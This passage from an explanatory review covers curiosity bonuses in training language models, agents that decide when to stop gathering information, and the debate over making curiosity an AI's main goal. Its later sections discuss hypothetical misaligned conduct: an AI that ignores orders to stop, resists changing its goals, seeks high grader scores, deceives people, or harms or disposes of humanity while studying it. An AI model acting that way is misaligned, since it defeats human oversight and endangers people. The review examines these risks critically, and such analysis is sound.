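At a weight of 5, the model did worse than with plain GRPO on both measures, even though wrong answers never earned a bonus. One possible reason is that a large weight can make a less accurate model earn more reward than an accurate one. Suppose a right answer earns 1 plus the weighted novelty, and a wrong answer earns nothing. At a weight of 1, a model that is always right with a novelty of 0.1 earns 1.1 on average, while a model that is right 80 per cent of the time with a novelty of 0.3 earns 1.04. At a weight of 5, the first earns 1.5 and the second earns 2. Hu and colleagues report only the final scores, which could also reflect unstable or slower learning.

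Their result does change one conclusion from 2025. They kept the weight at 1 for all 250 steps, and the bonus stayed active throughout, yet performance improved. Reducing the weight may therefore be necessary only for bonuses that also reward uncertainty or wrong answers. (They compared the weights on the same benchmarks that they used for their main results, so some of the advantage of a weight of 1 may be specific to those tests.)

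The choice of novelty measure also mattered. Replacing the original measure with the model's own surprise, which is close to Dai and colleagues' first bonus, lowered pass@16 from 73.2 to 67.9. Counting new four-word sequences instead gave 68.2, perhaps because a model can earn that bonus by rewording the same solution.

### Disagreement about what to reward

Yang and colleagues make a similar criticism of bonuses based on token probabilities, pointing out that a model can raise its novelty score by writing incoherently. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had tried to guard against this in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. Their method, CoVo, trains models without known answers. It rewards reasoning that leads steadily to one answer and adds a bonus for improbable steps, with a penalty to keep a few very unlikely tokens from dominating the bonus. Hu and colleagues restrict their bonus to correct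 answers, but CoVo can't do this without known answers.

The methods in the survey differ on which responses get a bonus. One, i-MENTOR, rewards novelty only in wrong responses, the opposite of ExTra's rule. INTUITOR uses the model's certainty as its only reward, whereas Dai and colleagues reward uncertainty. DACE penalizes certainty on hard problems and rewards it on easy ones. Each method can be reasonable at some stage of learning, but Yang and colleagues found no study that compares such methods on a shared benchmark.

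The survey also observes that most methods use fixed settings that may not suit other tasks or later stages of training. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), for example, adds one bonus for unusual responses and another for usefulness, each with a fixed weight of 0.1. EIPO and Agent57 adjusted the weight according to task reward in Atari games. The survey suggests that adaptive schedules and separate policies for exploring might help language models too.

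### Whether the trained model stays curious

None of these experiments tested for a lasting drive to explore. They measured accuracy, pass@k, entropy and the variety of responses, mostly on problems where trying an unusual method could help. Hu and colleagues found that their trained model still gave more varied solutions when it no longer received a bonus. That is a lasting effect of the training, but a model can have a wider range of methods without preferring unfamiliar ones. Zhang and colleagues report that their bonus led to shorter and more focused responses, which a drive to keep exploring would be unlikely to produce.

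If the model trained with the bonus chose slow, unfamiliar methods on easy problems more often than a model trained without it, even when told to be brief, that would be better evidence of a drive. The behavior would resemble that of the robot that tours rooms when it already has the toolbox.

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, object to calling these bonuses "curiosity". In their view, a curious agent predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions through its own actions, chooses actions for what it expects to learn, and retains what it has learned. The bonuses in CDE and CoVo measure how unusual the model's own output is, so they fail the first requirement. A mathematics problem, however, offers hardly any environment to predict. Writing a token simply adds it to the text, and the unknown is which line of reasoning will earn the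 reward. The objection is stronger for agents that search the web or run experiments, because their actions can return information the model didn't have.

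## Language-model agents that decide when to stop gathering information

A language-model agent that searches the web, questions a patient or tests a program has to stop at some point and answer. Since late 2025, several groups have trained or prompted agents to choose that point well. Most of these systems have no curiosity bonus (λ is zero). They weigh the usefulness of more information against the resources needed to get it, so stopping at the right point depends on how well the agent judges that usefulness. They therefore test the stopping decision but not the effect of curiosity on it. One method does give novelty its own weight, but only in a signal that guides training.

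### When to guess and when to check

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) begins with a variant of Weitzman's closed boxes. One of three boxes holds a prize worth 1, and the agent knows how likely each box is to hold it. The agent can check a box, which multiplies its eventual reward by a discount factor γ, or commit to a box and end the game. Unlike Weitzman's searcher, it may commit to a box it hasn't checked.

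If the likeliest box holds the prize with probability q, committing to it is worth q. Checking it first is worth

γ × [q + (1 − q) × V],

where V is the value of the game with the remaining boxes if this one turns out to be empty. The agent should choose whichever is worth more. It can find V by making the same comparison for the smaller game, and a game with only one box left is worth 1.

In one of their examples, the probabilities are 0.04 for box A, 0.68 for B and 0.28 for C, and γ is 0.2. If B is empty, C holds the prize with probability 0.28/0.32, or 0.875, so V is 0.875. Checking B first is therefore worth 0.2 × (0.68 + 0.32 × 0.875) = 0.192. Committing to B at once is worth 0.68, so the agent should guess. With the same boxes and cheaper checks, the answer changes:

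| γ | Commit to B | Check B first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.192 | Commit |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.672 | Commit |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.768 | Check |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.871 | Check |

The switch comes at γ ≈ 0.708. Ding and colleagues summarize the policy as committing once the best probability exceeds γ, which would put the switch at 0.68. An agent following that simplified rule would check slightly too often, because the rule leaves out the chance that the agent finds B empty and then guesses wrong.

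They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 100 games with varying probabilities and discounts. Some versions of the agent received the probabilities, and some wrote out their reasoning before acting:

| Version | Games played optimally | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, no reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
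| Probabilities and reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| Optimal policy | 100% | 0.649 |

The first two versions could match the optimal policy only by luck, because it depends on numbers they didn't have. The last two versions had the same information, so comparing them is more useful. In the example above, the version without reasoning checked A, the least likely box, then checked B, then guessed C. An agent that always played that game this way would average about 0.05. Evidently, a small model can do the arithmetic only if it writes it out.

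### Agents that misjudge what they know

In practice, an agent has to estimate the probabilities. Ding and colleagues' second task used factual questions that the model could answer from memory or after retrieving text. Retrieving multiplied the reward by a factor γ between 0.1 and 0.65. The model answered 23 per cent of the questions correctly from memory and 58 per cent when it always retrieved. At γ = 0.5, retrieving earns an expected reward of about 0.29, so the agent should answer from memory only if its chance of being right is above 29 per cent.

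The model estimated that chance poorly. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average, and because it was right only 23 per cent of the time, most of that gap must have come from overconfidence. Ding and colleagues used other questions to measure how often the model was right at each level of stated confidence, then corrected its estimates to match. This reduced the gap to about 3 points, and they put the corrected estimates in the prompt.

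Without written reasoning, the agent retrieved text for 98 per cent of the questions, almost regardless of how much retrieval reduced its reward. With reasoning, it retrieved for 61 per cent, but it still responded only weakly to the size of the reduction. It tended to answer if it came up with a plausible candidate and to retrieve otherwise. With the corrected confidence, it retrieved more when the reduction was small and less when it was large. The average reward rose only a little, from 0.283 to 0.293.

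In the third task, the agent had to answer a question about a data file without knowing three settings of the file's format, such as which character separated the columns. The file's name gave clues to its format, and each test revealed one setting. The agent could also guess the settings and run its program, which might produce the answer immediately. Tests and runs both reduced the reward.

Suppose each test multiplies the reward by 0.9 and the agent's guess about each of three settings is right 67 per cent of the time. All three guesses are right about 30 per cent of the time. If a run reduces the reward as much as one test, testing everything first gives an expected reward of 0.66. Running the program first, and testing everything only if that fails, gives 0.68. If a run reduces the reward as much as four tests, testing first gives 0.48 and running first gives 0.42, so the agent should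 test first.

The prompted agent never ran a program before testing something, however much tests and runs reduced the reward. Neither did an agent trained by reinforcement learning on the discounted reward, although its training data contained the link between file names and formats. Ding and colleagues then trained a small separate network to predict the format from the name. Agents given this network's probabilities sometimes ran the program first, and did so less often when each run reduced the reward more. The average reward rose from 0.229 to 0.240 without reinforcement learning and from 0.259 to 0.268 with it.

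The trained agent's gain was statistically significant only where a run cost no more than a test. A fixed rule of first running the program with the predicted format did about as well as the agent unless a run cost as much as four tests. The agent's main advantage over such rules is that designers don't need to know the costs in advance.

Poor probabilities can also lower the agent's reward. When the agent received confidently wrong probabilities, its reward dropped to 0.203, compared with 0.259 for the trained agent that received none.

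### Learning from nearly identical conversations

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, trained the stopping decision directly. Their agent has two actions, continue and terminate. In the medical version, one model asks a simulated patient questions, and the agent decides after each answer whether to go on. When it terminates, another model makes the diagnosis. They built the training data in four steps:

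1. The diagnosis model attempts a diagnosis 50 times from each partial conversation, and the share of correct attempts becomes that conversation's score.
2. A program looks for a single question and answer that raise the score by at least 50 percentage points. The conversation up to that answer gets the label "terminate".
3. OpenAI's model GPT-4o replaces the last question with a different one, repeatedly if necessary, until the score is below 30 per cent. The altered conversation gets the label "continue".
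4. GPT-4o writes an explanation for each decision, and the agent trains on the explanations and the decisions.

Suppose the diagnosis model is right 20 per cent of the time after four questions. A fifth question reveals that the patient's chest pain comes with sudden fear, and the model's accuracy rises to 80 per cent. If the fifth question had been about childhood illnesses, accuracy might have stayed at 20 per cent. The two conversations have the same length and the same first four answers, so the agent can tell them apart only by the last exchange.

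A model trained on ordinary conversations, without such pairs, became more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. The untrained model, Qwen2.5-3B, rarely stopped at any point. The model trained with the pairs became much more likely to stop when the patient gave an answer that made a diagnosis possible.

Liu and colleagues compared each agent with a policy that always stopped after the same number of questions, set to that agent's average. Their method improved on its fixed policy by the widest margin. Its advantage was smaller on dermatology cases, which were unlike the training data. On those cases, the untrained model and the one trained on ordinary conversations both did worse than their fixed policies.

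In mathematics, the agent decided after each stretch of reasoning whether to answer or continue. Changing a single step seldom affected the result, so the "continue" examples came from cutting the reasoning back further. The trained agent solved more of the 2025 AIME problems than the untrained model and used fewer tokens.

The medical method depends on finding one decisive answer. Only 51 of the 261 test conversations in the main evaluation had one, so the measure of stopping at exactly the right point covers a minority of cases. The benefit of the written explanations is also unclear. On 102 conversations, half of them altered, the untrained model made the right decision 57 per cent of the time. Training on the pairs alone raised this to 85 per cent, but training on the pairs with explanations raised it only to 66. Liu and colleagues argue that the explanations still gave the model more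 general internal representations. Their evidence is that a simple classifier scored 77 per cent on representations learned with explanations and 65 per cent on those learned without them, but it was tested on only about 30 conversations and the margins of error overlap widely.

The labels also don't account for any penalty for asking a question. To make the agent ask fewer questions, designers would probably have to retrain it, whereas Ding and colleagues could change the penalty in the prompt. Further reinforcement learning made the medical conversations longer. The reward was 1 for each correct decision and −1 for each wrong one, with no penalty for asking another question.

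### A usefulness score with a weight on novelty

Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, score every search while the agent is in training:

usefulness = ρ × novelty + (1 − ρ) × effectiveness.

Novelty is 1 minus the similarity between the new passages and the closest ones from earlier searches. Effectiveness measures how much the text the agent chose to read raised the model's probability of giving the known correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number ρ, also between 0 and 1, is the nearest thing to a curiosity weight in these systems. It doesn't enter the reward. A controller uses the score to send the agent one of two messages:

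- If the score stays below a threshold for several searches in a row, the controller tells the agent to stop searching.
- If the agent tries to answer while recent scores are high and its probability of giving the correct answer is still low, the controller tells it to search once more.

Suppose ρ is 0.3, the threshold is 0.2 and the controller waits for two low scores in a row. A search with novelty 0.2 and effectiveness 0 scores 0.06. The next has novelty 0.3 and effectiveness 0.1, which gives 0.16, so the controller stops the agent from searching further. If the second score had been above 0.2, the count of low scores would have reset. Waiting for a second low score keeps the agent from giving up after one badly worded query.

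With a high enough ρ, novelty alone can keep the search going. An irrelevant passage with novelty 0.8 would score 0.24, above the threshold, so a series of such passages would never trigger the message to stop. With ρ at 0.2, the same passage would score 0.16.

The controller intervenes less often as training goes on, and the finished agent works without it because measuring effectiveness requires the correct answer, which is available only in training. The agent also learns to choose which passages to read in full after seeing each one's title and opening sentence.

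An agent with 7 billion parameters averaged 47.9 per cent correct on seven sets of questions. Xiong and colleagues report a gain of 9.4 points over Search-R1, an earlier agent trained on the correctness of its final answers. They compare against the weaker of two versions of Search-R1, and the gain over the stronger version is about 4.7 points. A smaller agent, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 41.1 per cent. It averaged 38.0 without the messages to stop or continue and 36.4 without the training in selective reading, so better stopping accounts for only part of the improvement.

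### Too late or too early

Xiong and colleagues also measured the cost of each kind of mistake. They made the smaller agent search once more after it had decided to answer, and in a separate test they removed its last search. Natural Questions is a set of general factual questions, while HotpotQA requires combining facts from several passages. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Questions | Average searches | Accuracy | One search more | One search fewer |
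|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.6 | 53.3 | 51.8 | 40.1 |
| HotpotQA | 2.4 | 40.2 | 38.1 | 29.4 |

Stopping one search too early lowered accuracy five to nine times as much as stopping one search too late. On Natural Questions, stopping early often meant not searching at all, which probably explains some of the loss. The extra search lowered accuracy slightly even though it carried no penalty, perhaps because more text is more likely to include something irrelevant that distracts the model.

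These figures leave out the penalty for searching. In Ding and colleagues' questions, one retrieval at γ = 0.5 halves the reward, so an unnecessary one is a serious mistake. Whether an agent should lean towards stopping early or late depends on both this penalty and the accuracy it could lose.

Ding and colleagues mostly saw agents stop too late, retrieving text almost regardless of the penalty or testing a file when they could have tried the program. The mistakes were less one-sided when the agent reasoned about factual questions. Liu and colleagues also found stopping too late more common than stopping too early, because their untrained model rarely stopped.

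Xiong and colleagues found that agents searched too much on some questions and too little on others. On Natural Questions, the agent averaged 2.0 searches without the controller's training and 1.6 with it. On HotpotQA, it averaged 1.8 without the training and 2.4 with it. They also sorted 200 HotpotQA failures by cause and found that removing the messages to stop or continue mainly increased failures from too little searching. A constant bonus for each search would therefore have helped on the harder questions but made the agent search even more on the easier ones.

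All three studies trained small open models, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and larger models may make different mistakes.

### Intending to explore

The easiest way to make a language-model agent more curious would be to tell it to explore. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models proposed experiments in seven search problems, such as choosing the amino acids at four positions in a protein. Each run had ten rounds and a fixed budget, so the models couldn't stop early and could only choose how much new experiments should differ from earlier ones.

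Another model read the agents' written reasoning and rated their intention to explore from 0 to 1. Akke and colleagues compared this rating with the novelty of the agents' proposals. They defined novelty as the share of components in which a proposal differs from the most similar candidate already tested, so changing one of the protein's four positions gives a novelty of 0.25. They also adjusted for exploration being easier in the early rounds.

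Exploration came up in 92 per cent of the written reasoning, but the rating did not correlate with novelty or with how rarely the model had used the chosen options before. It correlated only weakly with the number of options the model tried for the first time.

Akke and colleagues don't think the models were insincere. When the reasoning suggested exploring particular options, the next batch of experiments included at least one of them 94 per cent of the time. But the plans themselves stayed close to earlier experiments. Akke and colleagues call this a gap in competence and attribute it to the list of past results in the prompt, which seems to anchor the models' choices.

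To test that explanation, they removed the list and let the agent learn from past results only through a statistical tool. Stated intention and novelty then matched more closely. However, they also switched off the tool's filters in this version, which limited the agent's ability to impose its own preferences. It is unclear whether removing the list improved the final results, because some of the problems reward staying close to a good candidate.

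### Tuning curiosity by instruction

Akke and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt in every round, telling the model to consider every candidate and to think about reducing uncertainty as well as improving results. None of their measures of exploration changed. They tried only one fairly mild wording, and the experiment doesn't show whether an instruction could make an agent search for longer before it stops. Reading the model's reasoning would be a poor way to check whether such an instruction had worked, because the reasoning mentioned exploration nearly every time anyway.

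The statistical tool had more effect. It estimates each candidate's result and the uncertainty of that estimate. One of its ranking rules multiplies the uncertainty by a weight and adds it to the estimated result. The weight works as a curiosity weight, much like β in active inference. Raising it predictably moves uncertain candidates up the ranking, which an instruction to explore doesn't do.

With the tool, the models' stated intentions did correlate with the novelty of their proposals. Their preference for uncertain candidates moved about halfway towards that of statistical methods designed to seek uncertainty. The shift was limited partly because the language model still chose the final batch and its prompt still included the list of past results. Designers could control exploration more reliably by letting the tool make the final choice, but they would lose any chemistry knowledge the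 model would have added.

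## Proposals to make curiosity an AI's own goal

The systems described so far mostly use curiosity to help with a task their designers chose. Elon Musk has proposed making curiosity the goal itself. When he launched his company xAI in July 2023, he argued that the safest advanced AI would be as curious as possible, because it would find people interesting and want them to continue existing. In the summed reward, this means dropping the task reward and keeping only the curiosity bonus, which leaves no weight to adjust. Critics reply that such an AI would be dangerous and that nobody knows how to build it. People also disagree about whether a capable AI needs a curiosity drive at all.

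### Musk's argument

Musk presented the plan as a second choice, saying on the day of the launch that he would pause work on superintelligent AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, NBC San Diego reported. The company's website gave its goal as understanding "the true nature of the universe", according to Dezeen. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) covered a talk two days after the launch in which Musk said this goal would protect people because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He added that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined were probably less interesting than humanity.

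Musk also preferred curiosity to a moral code. Designers who program morality have to decide whose morality to use, and he worried that an AI trained to be good could become the opposite.

He gave a fuller version in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who asked why an AI wouldn't find robots more interesting than people. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would free enough resources for only a minuscule increase in the number of robots, all much alike. He said the AI would also lose the information associated with humanity and never see how humanity developed.

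In this version, people only have to be worth more to the AI than the resources they use, even if they aren't the most interesting thing in the universe. Those resources could be very small. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth alone. And because extinction is irreversible, even an AI that had lost interest in people might keep them in case they later did something it hadn't predicted.

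Musk claims only that curiosity improves the odds. He told Patel that "these things are only probabilities", and that he doesn't expect humans to control anything vastly more intelligent than they are. In August 2026 he repeated the point about control to the staff of Cursor, a programming company he had bought. He said his company, by then called SpaceXAI, should therefore be the first to build technology that controls AI automatically, according to Știrile ProTV's *Elon Musk, predicție sumbră despre inteligența artificială*.

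Musk's proposal has hardly changed. In an interview that aired in October 2026, translated in TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈* ("Musk's latest interview"), he called truth-seeking and curiosity essential to safety and predicted that a curious AI would want to foster humanity and watch it evolve. But he also said that an AI a million times more intelligent than people probably wouldn't care about them, and might leave them alone as people leave chimpanzees in the jungle. The comparison doesn't help his case much. Many scientists find chimpanzees fascinating, but the species is endangered, mainly because people want its habitat for other things.

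### Interesting compared with what?

Scott Alexander replied to the plan within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this rarely ends well for the flies.

He argues in part that being more interesting than rocks isn't enough. Suppose an AI rates a lifeless solar system at 1, humanity at 10 and a planet of specially designed creatures at 15. Musk is right that humanity beats the lifeless system, but an AI that maximizes interest would still choose the creatures over humanity if it couldn't have both. Zvi makes the same criticism of the later version in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk compares humanity with trivial alternatives, while a maximizer would compare it with everything it could make. If identical robots are dull, the AI can build robots that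 differ. Musk's point about resources partly answers this, since an AI with a whole galaxy could have the creatures and keep Earth too, but only if Earth is never the easiest place to build the next thing.

The AI's preferences would depend on how it measures curiosity, and the measures used in reinforcement learning fail in different ways. An AI rewarded for prediction error would prefer a screen of random noise to any human society. Alexander expects most formal definitions of curiosity to have some superstimulus like this, which people would find very boring. Rewards for learning progress or information gain avoid the problem with noise, but they fade as the AI comes to understand people. Alexander compares this to scientists who built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, found out what happened, and went back to other experiments, including some in which rats drowned.

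An AI could also study people without leaving their society intact. Alexander suggests that it might dissect a few thousand, work out the general principles and simulate the rest, or scan everyone and then dispose of the originals. Keeping eight billion people alive and free takes a lot of resources if the aim is only to answer questions about them. If the scans contained everything the AI wanted to know, destroying humanity would lose no information, and Musk's main reason for preserving it would disappear. If simulated people behaved differently from real ones in ways the AI couldn't correct, living people would remain useful to it. Researchers can measure how well today's simulations predict human behavior, but not how well a superintelligence's would.

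A curious AI might also preserve people without treating them well. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Curiosity bonuses can already favor harm in a small way. For example, one bonus rewarded the player's death in the game *Kaboom!*.

Zvi distinguishes seeing interesting things from understanding the universe, two goals that Musk treats as one. Musk had said that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to know where humanity will go. Zvi answers that this question is easiest to settle if humanity goes nowhere. Alexander similarly describes an AI that empties the solar system because it wants to know the position of every atom there.

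Neither example applies to every kind of curiosity. An AI rewarded for having little uncertainty left would gain from making the world simpler. An AI rewarded for each piece of information it gathers would run out of reward in an empty solar system, so it would have reason to keep the world complicated, though not to keep it pleasant. A designer would have to choose between these rewards before knowing which side effects mattered.

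Researchers could test part of Musk's argument on a small scale by training agents on curiosity alone in a simulated world with creatures that an agent can watch, ignore, cage or destroy. If his argument is right, most agents would leave the creatures alive and free, even once they could predict the creatures' behavior. Agents that caged the creatures, killed them to see what happened or abandoned them for something else would be evidence against it. If the result depended on how curiosity was measured, "maximally curious" would be too vague to serve as a safety plan. Even a favorable result would not show what happens when the agent is far more capable than the creatures' designers.

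### Whether training could install the goal

Alexander's other main objection is that nobody could build a maximally curious AI on purpose. Designers can reward an AI for acting curious and penalize it when it doesn't, but many different goals would produce the same behavior in training. An AI that explored the Guatemalan jungle and sent probes to Neptune's moons might be curious in the way its designers hoped, or it might care only about things that already exist. In the second case, it might try to stop people from having children, because the children's future actions would complicate its picture of the world.

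Alexander acknowledges that this problem affects every goal, but he thinks it is worse for curiosity. Companies can use AIs that follow orders for ordinary work now, and discover many faults before the systems become powerful. It's less clear what office work a maximally curious AI would do. Some researchers also hope that slightly superhuman AIs will help make later ones safe, but a curious AI might prefer to study something else, such as insects. The owner of an AI that follows orders could still tell it to be curious, and could tell it to stop if it began to hurt people, whereas an AI whose own goal is curiosity would have no reason to obey.

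He is also unconvinced by Musk's worry that moral training might flip an AI's values. ChatGPT's training against Nazism seems to have made it anti-Nazi, and if values did flip, a curious AI could come to hate anything interesting.

Musk's description of how xAI would pursue its goal does little to answer these objections. When Patel asked how Grok, the company's model, would stay truth-seeking as it became smarter, Musk talked about sound axioms, testing designs against physical reality, and tools for tracing a model's mistakes to their origin. None of these is a reward for curiosity. Patel objected that Soviet and Nazi physicists were good at finding the truth about physics, but that this did not make them safe to empower. An AI could likewise be right about a rocket engine and deceive people about what it had done. Musk replied that people already deceive each other all the time.

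### Drive or calculation

Musk's argument assumes that curiosity can be a goal in its own right. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an intelligent AI need not have this goal. They say it has to gather information but can do so by estimating how useful the information would be for its other goals, without enjoying discovery or caring about it for its own sake. They therefore reject the common inference that any sufficiently intelligent AI will be curious because it could hardly become intelligent without investigating things.

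One difficulty is that nobody can foresee the use of some information. A person might dig up an odd patch of ground out of curiosity and find treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI could learn from such cases that some kinds of investigation are useful even when they seem pointless. Suppose that two of the last 1,000 odd patches hid something worth 500 each. An odd patch is then worth 1 on average, so the AI should dig whenever the resources needed are worth less than 1. It doesn't need to know what it might find, and it can revise the estimate as results come in. Human curiosity adjusts more slowly. People long enjoyed stories about Thor throwing lightning, and the mathematics that explains lightning often bores students.

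They compare adding a curiosity drive to such an AI with taking a pill that makes a person love opening car doors. Opening the door is useful for getting in, but a person who loved it for its own sake might keep opening and closing it and never go shopping. The robot that toured unseen rooms with the toolbox in its hand had the same fault.

Animals may need a curiosity drive for reasons that don't apply to software. A young animal has to learn about its surroundings itself, within one lifetime, because it can't copy an experienced adult's brain. Programs can share what they learn. For example, a fleet of 100 robots might estimate a 70 per cent chance that the toolbox in a typical building is in the east wing. Seventy robots could go straight east and 30 straight west, each acting as though certain, and then pool their results. The fleet would explore efficiently without any single robot looking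 around. Statisticians call a randomized version of this *posterior sampling*. Recordings of people making mistakes and trying odd things may also save an AI from trying them itself.

The claim that calculation can replace a drive is largely theoretical, and the caterpillar and the search for offers illustrate it. Only experiments can show whether training will produce an AI that calculates. The small language models in the previous section often misjudged the value of a search, and an agent that underestimates this value can benefit from a bonus. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that AIs might acquire drives of their own, particularly if their training rewards random exploration early on. They are more confident that such drives wouldn't resemble human curiosity.

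They also suggest that an AI that starts with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation, which is harder to reconcile with the rest of their argument. In the same essay, an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes refuses to become one that wants happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. By that reasoning, an AI that values discovery for its own sake should refuse to give up its curiosity, because it would then make fewer discoveries. It would replace the drive only if curiosity were a habit that served its other goals, or if those goals mattered more to it. They allow for an AI that prefers to keep its drive, but that exception covers the case Musk has in mind, in which curiosity is the AI's main goal.

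### Building the drive in anyway

Some alignment researchers expect advanced AIs to have a curiosity drive simply because developers will put it there. They think developers will write the reward function by hand and include a curiosity term, because training in complicated environments fails without one. An AI that can't yet estimate the value of information needs some other reason to explore. A few researchers argue that an intrinsic drive, such as curiosity or a desire for control over its surroundings, is nearly enough to make a powerful AI, and that the hard part is getting such an AI to care about anything else.

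Unlike Musk, those who hold this view mostly regard the drive as a danger, because it helps the AI become capable and then competes with whatever people want from the AI. Suppose rescuing someone from a burning house is worth 100 to a robot, and each minute of delay lowers the chance of success by two percentage points. A minute spent watching the fire then lowers the expected value of the rescue by 2. If the fire is unfamiliar and watching it for that minute earns a curiosity bonus of 5, the robot will stay to watch at any curiosity weight above 0.4. A robot whose only goal was the rescue would still look for exits and check the stairs, because that helps it reach the person and get them out.

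Developers might be able to remove the curiosity term once the AI is intelligent enough to judge when exploring is useful. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a chess player doesn't need a separate drive to protect pawns, and will probably play better without one. But a trained AI can keep what it learned from a bonus after the bonus is removed, so developers would need to check that it no longer sacrificed other goals for novelty.

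The premise that learning needs a curiosity drive can be tested, and the evidence is mixed. In the Atari tests, bonuses helped greatly on a few games but gave no general advantage. Language models start from an enormous record of human exploration, and most of the search agents in the previous section had no curiosity bonus. The premise would gain support if systems trained without a bonus kept failing at long, open-ended tasks that otherwise identical systems with one could learn, and it would lose support if better planning and more data closed that gap. Whether the drive competes with human wishes is a separate question, because a bonus can help in training without leaving a drive behind.

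### When reward becomes a goal

Another argument, based on psychology, is that advanced AIs will come to value internal rewards above the ones people assign. In experiments that Edward Tolman reviewed in 1948, rats learned the layout of a maze without a food reward, and found their way quickly once food appeared. Deci reported in 1971 that people who had been paid to solve puzzles later spent less of their free time on them. If people and animals care so much about internal rewards, an AI that began to prefer its own might be approaching general intelligence.

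But even a very simple agent can be made to prefer internal reward. The robot at the front door does whenever its curiosity weight is high enough, and a program of a few dozen lines could too. In reinforcement learning, "internal" only describes which part of the software computes the reward. The preference would be more surprising in an AI whose designers had never rewarded novelty, and if it grew stronger in more capable models, that would be some evidence for the prediction.

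Another reply is that reward doesn't automatically become what an AI wants, whether it comes from inside or outside. The training algorithm uses reward to strengthen some tendencies and weaken others, and the AI may never represent the reward. A robot that received a bonus for entering new rooms could learn to value novelty, but it could also learn to open closed doors, or to search until it finds the toolbox. All three might earn the same reward in training.

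This reply is weaker for an AI that knows how its training works, because such an AI could pursue reward deliberately. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* reports signs of "fitness-seeking" in existing models, such as wanting a grader to score their behavior highly. Such a model might look curious only because it expected curiosity to score well.

These possibilities predict different behavior once the toolbox is in the robot's hand and the bonus is gone:

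| What the training left behind | An unseen room, at the price of a delay | A new kind of novelty, with no doors | Told that nobody scores exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation for the task | Ignores it | Ignores it | No change |
| A lasting drive for novelty | Enters if the delay is short enough | Investigates it | No change |
| A habit of opening doors | Enters | Ignores it | No change |
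| A wish for high scores | Enters if it expects a higher score | Investigates if it expects a higher score | Stops, if it believes this |

The first row holds only if the robot expects no later task in the same building. Otherwise, looking into an unseen room could be useful preparation that an observer might mistake for a drive. Another check is to give the robot a dull source of useful information, such as an inventory that offers the quickest way to find the toolbox. A robot that calculates will read the inventory, while one with a strong drive may leave it for something more novel.

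Real cases may be less clear-cut than the rows of the table, since a trained network needn't store the goals it pursues for their own sake separately from those it pursues as a means. Researchers can still measure how much task reward an agent gives up. With a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, a one-step detour reduces the reward's value by 1 and a two-step detour reduces it by 1.9. If the robot consistently takes the one-step detour to see a useless room but refuses the two-step detour, seeing the room is worth between 1 and 1.9 to it, even if its software no longer contains a curiosity weight.
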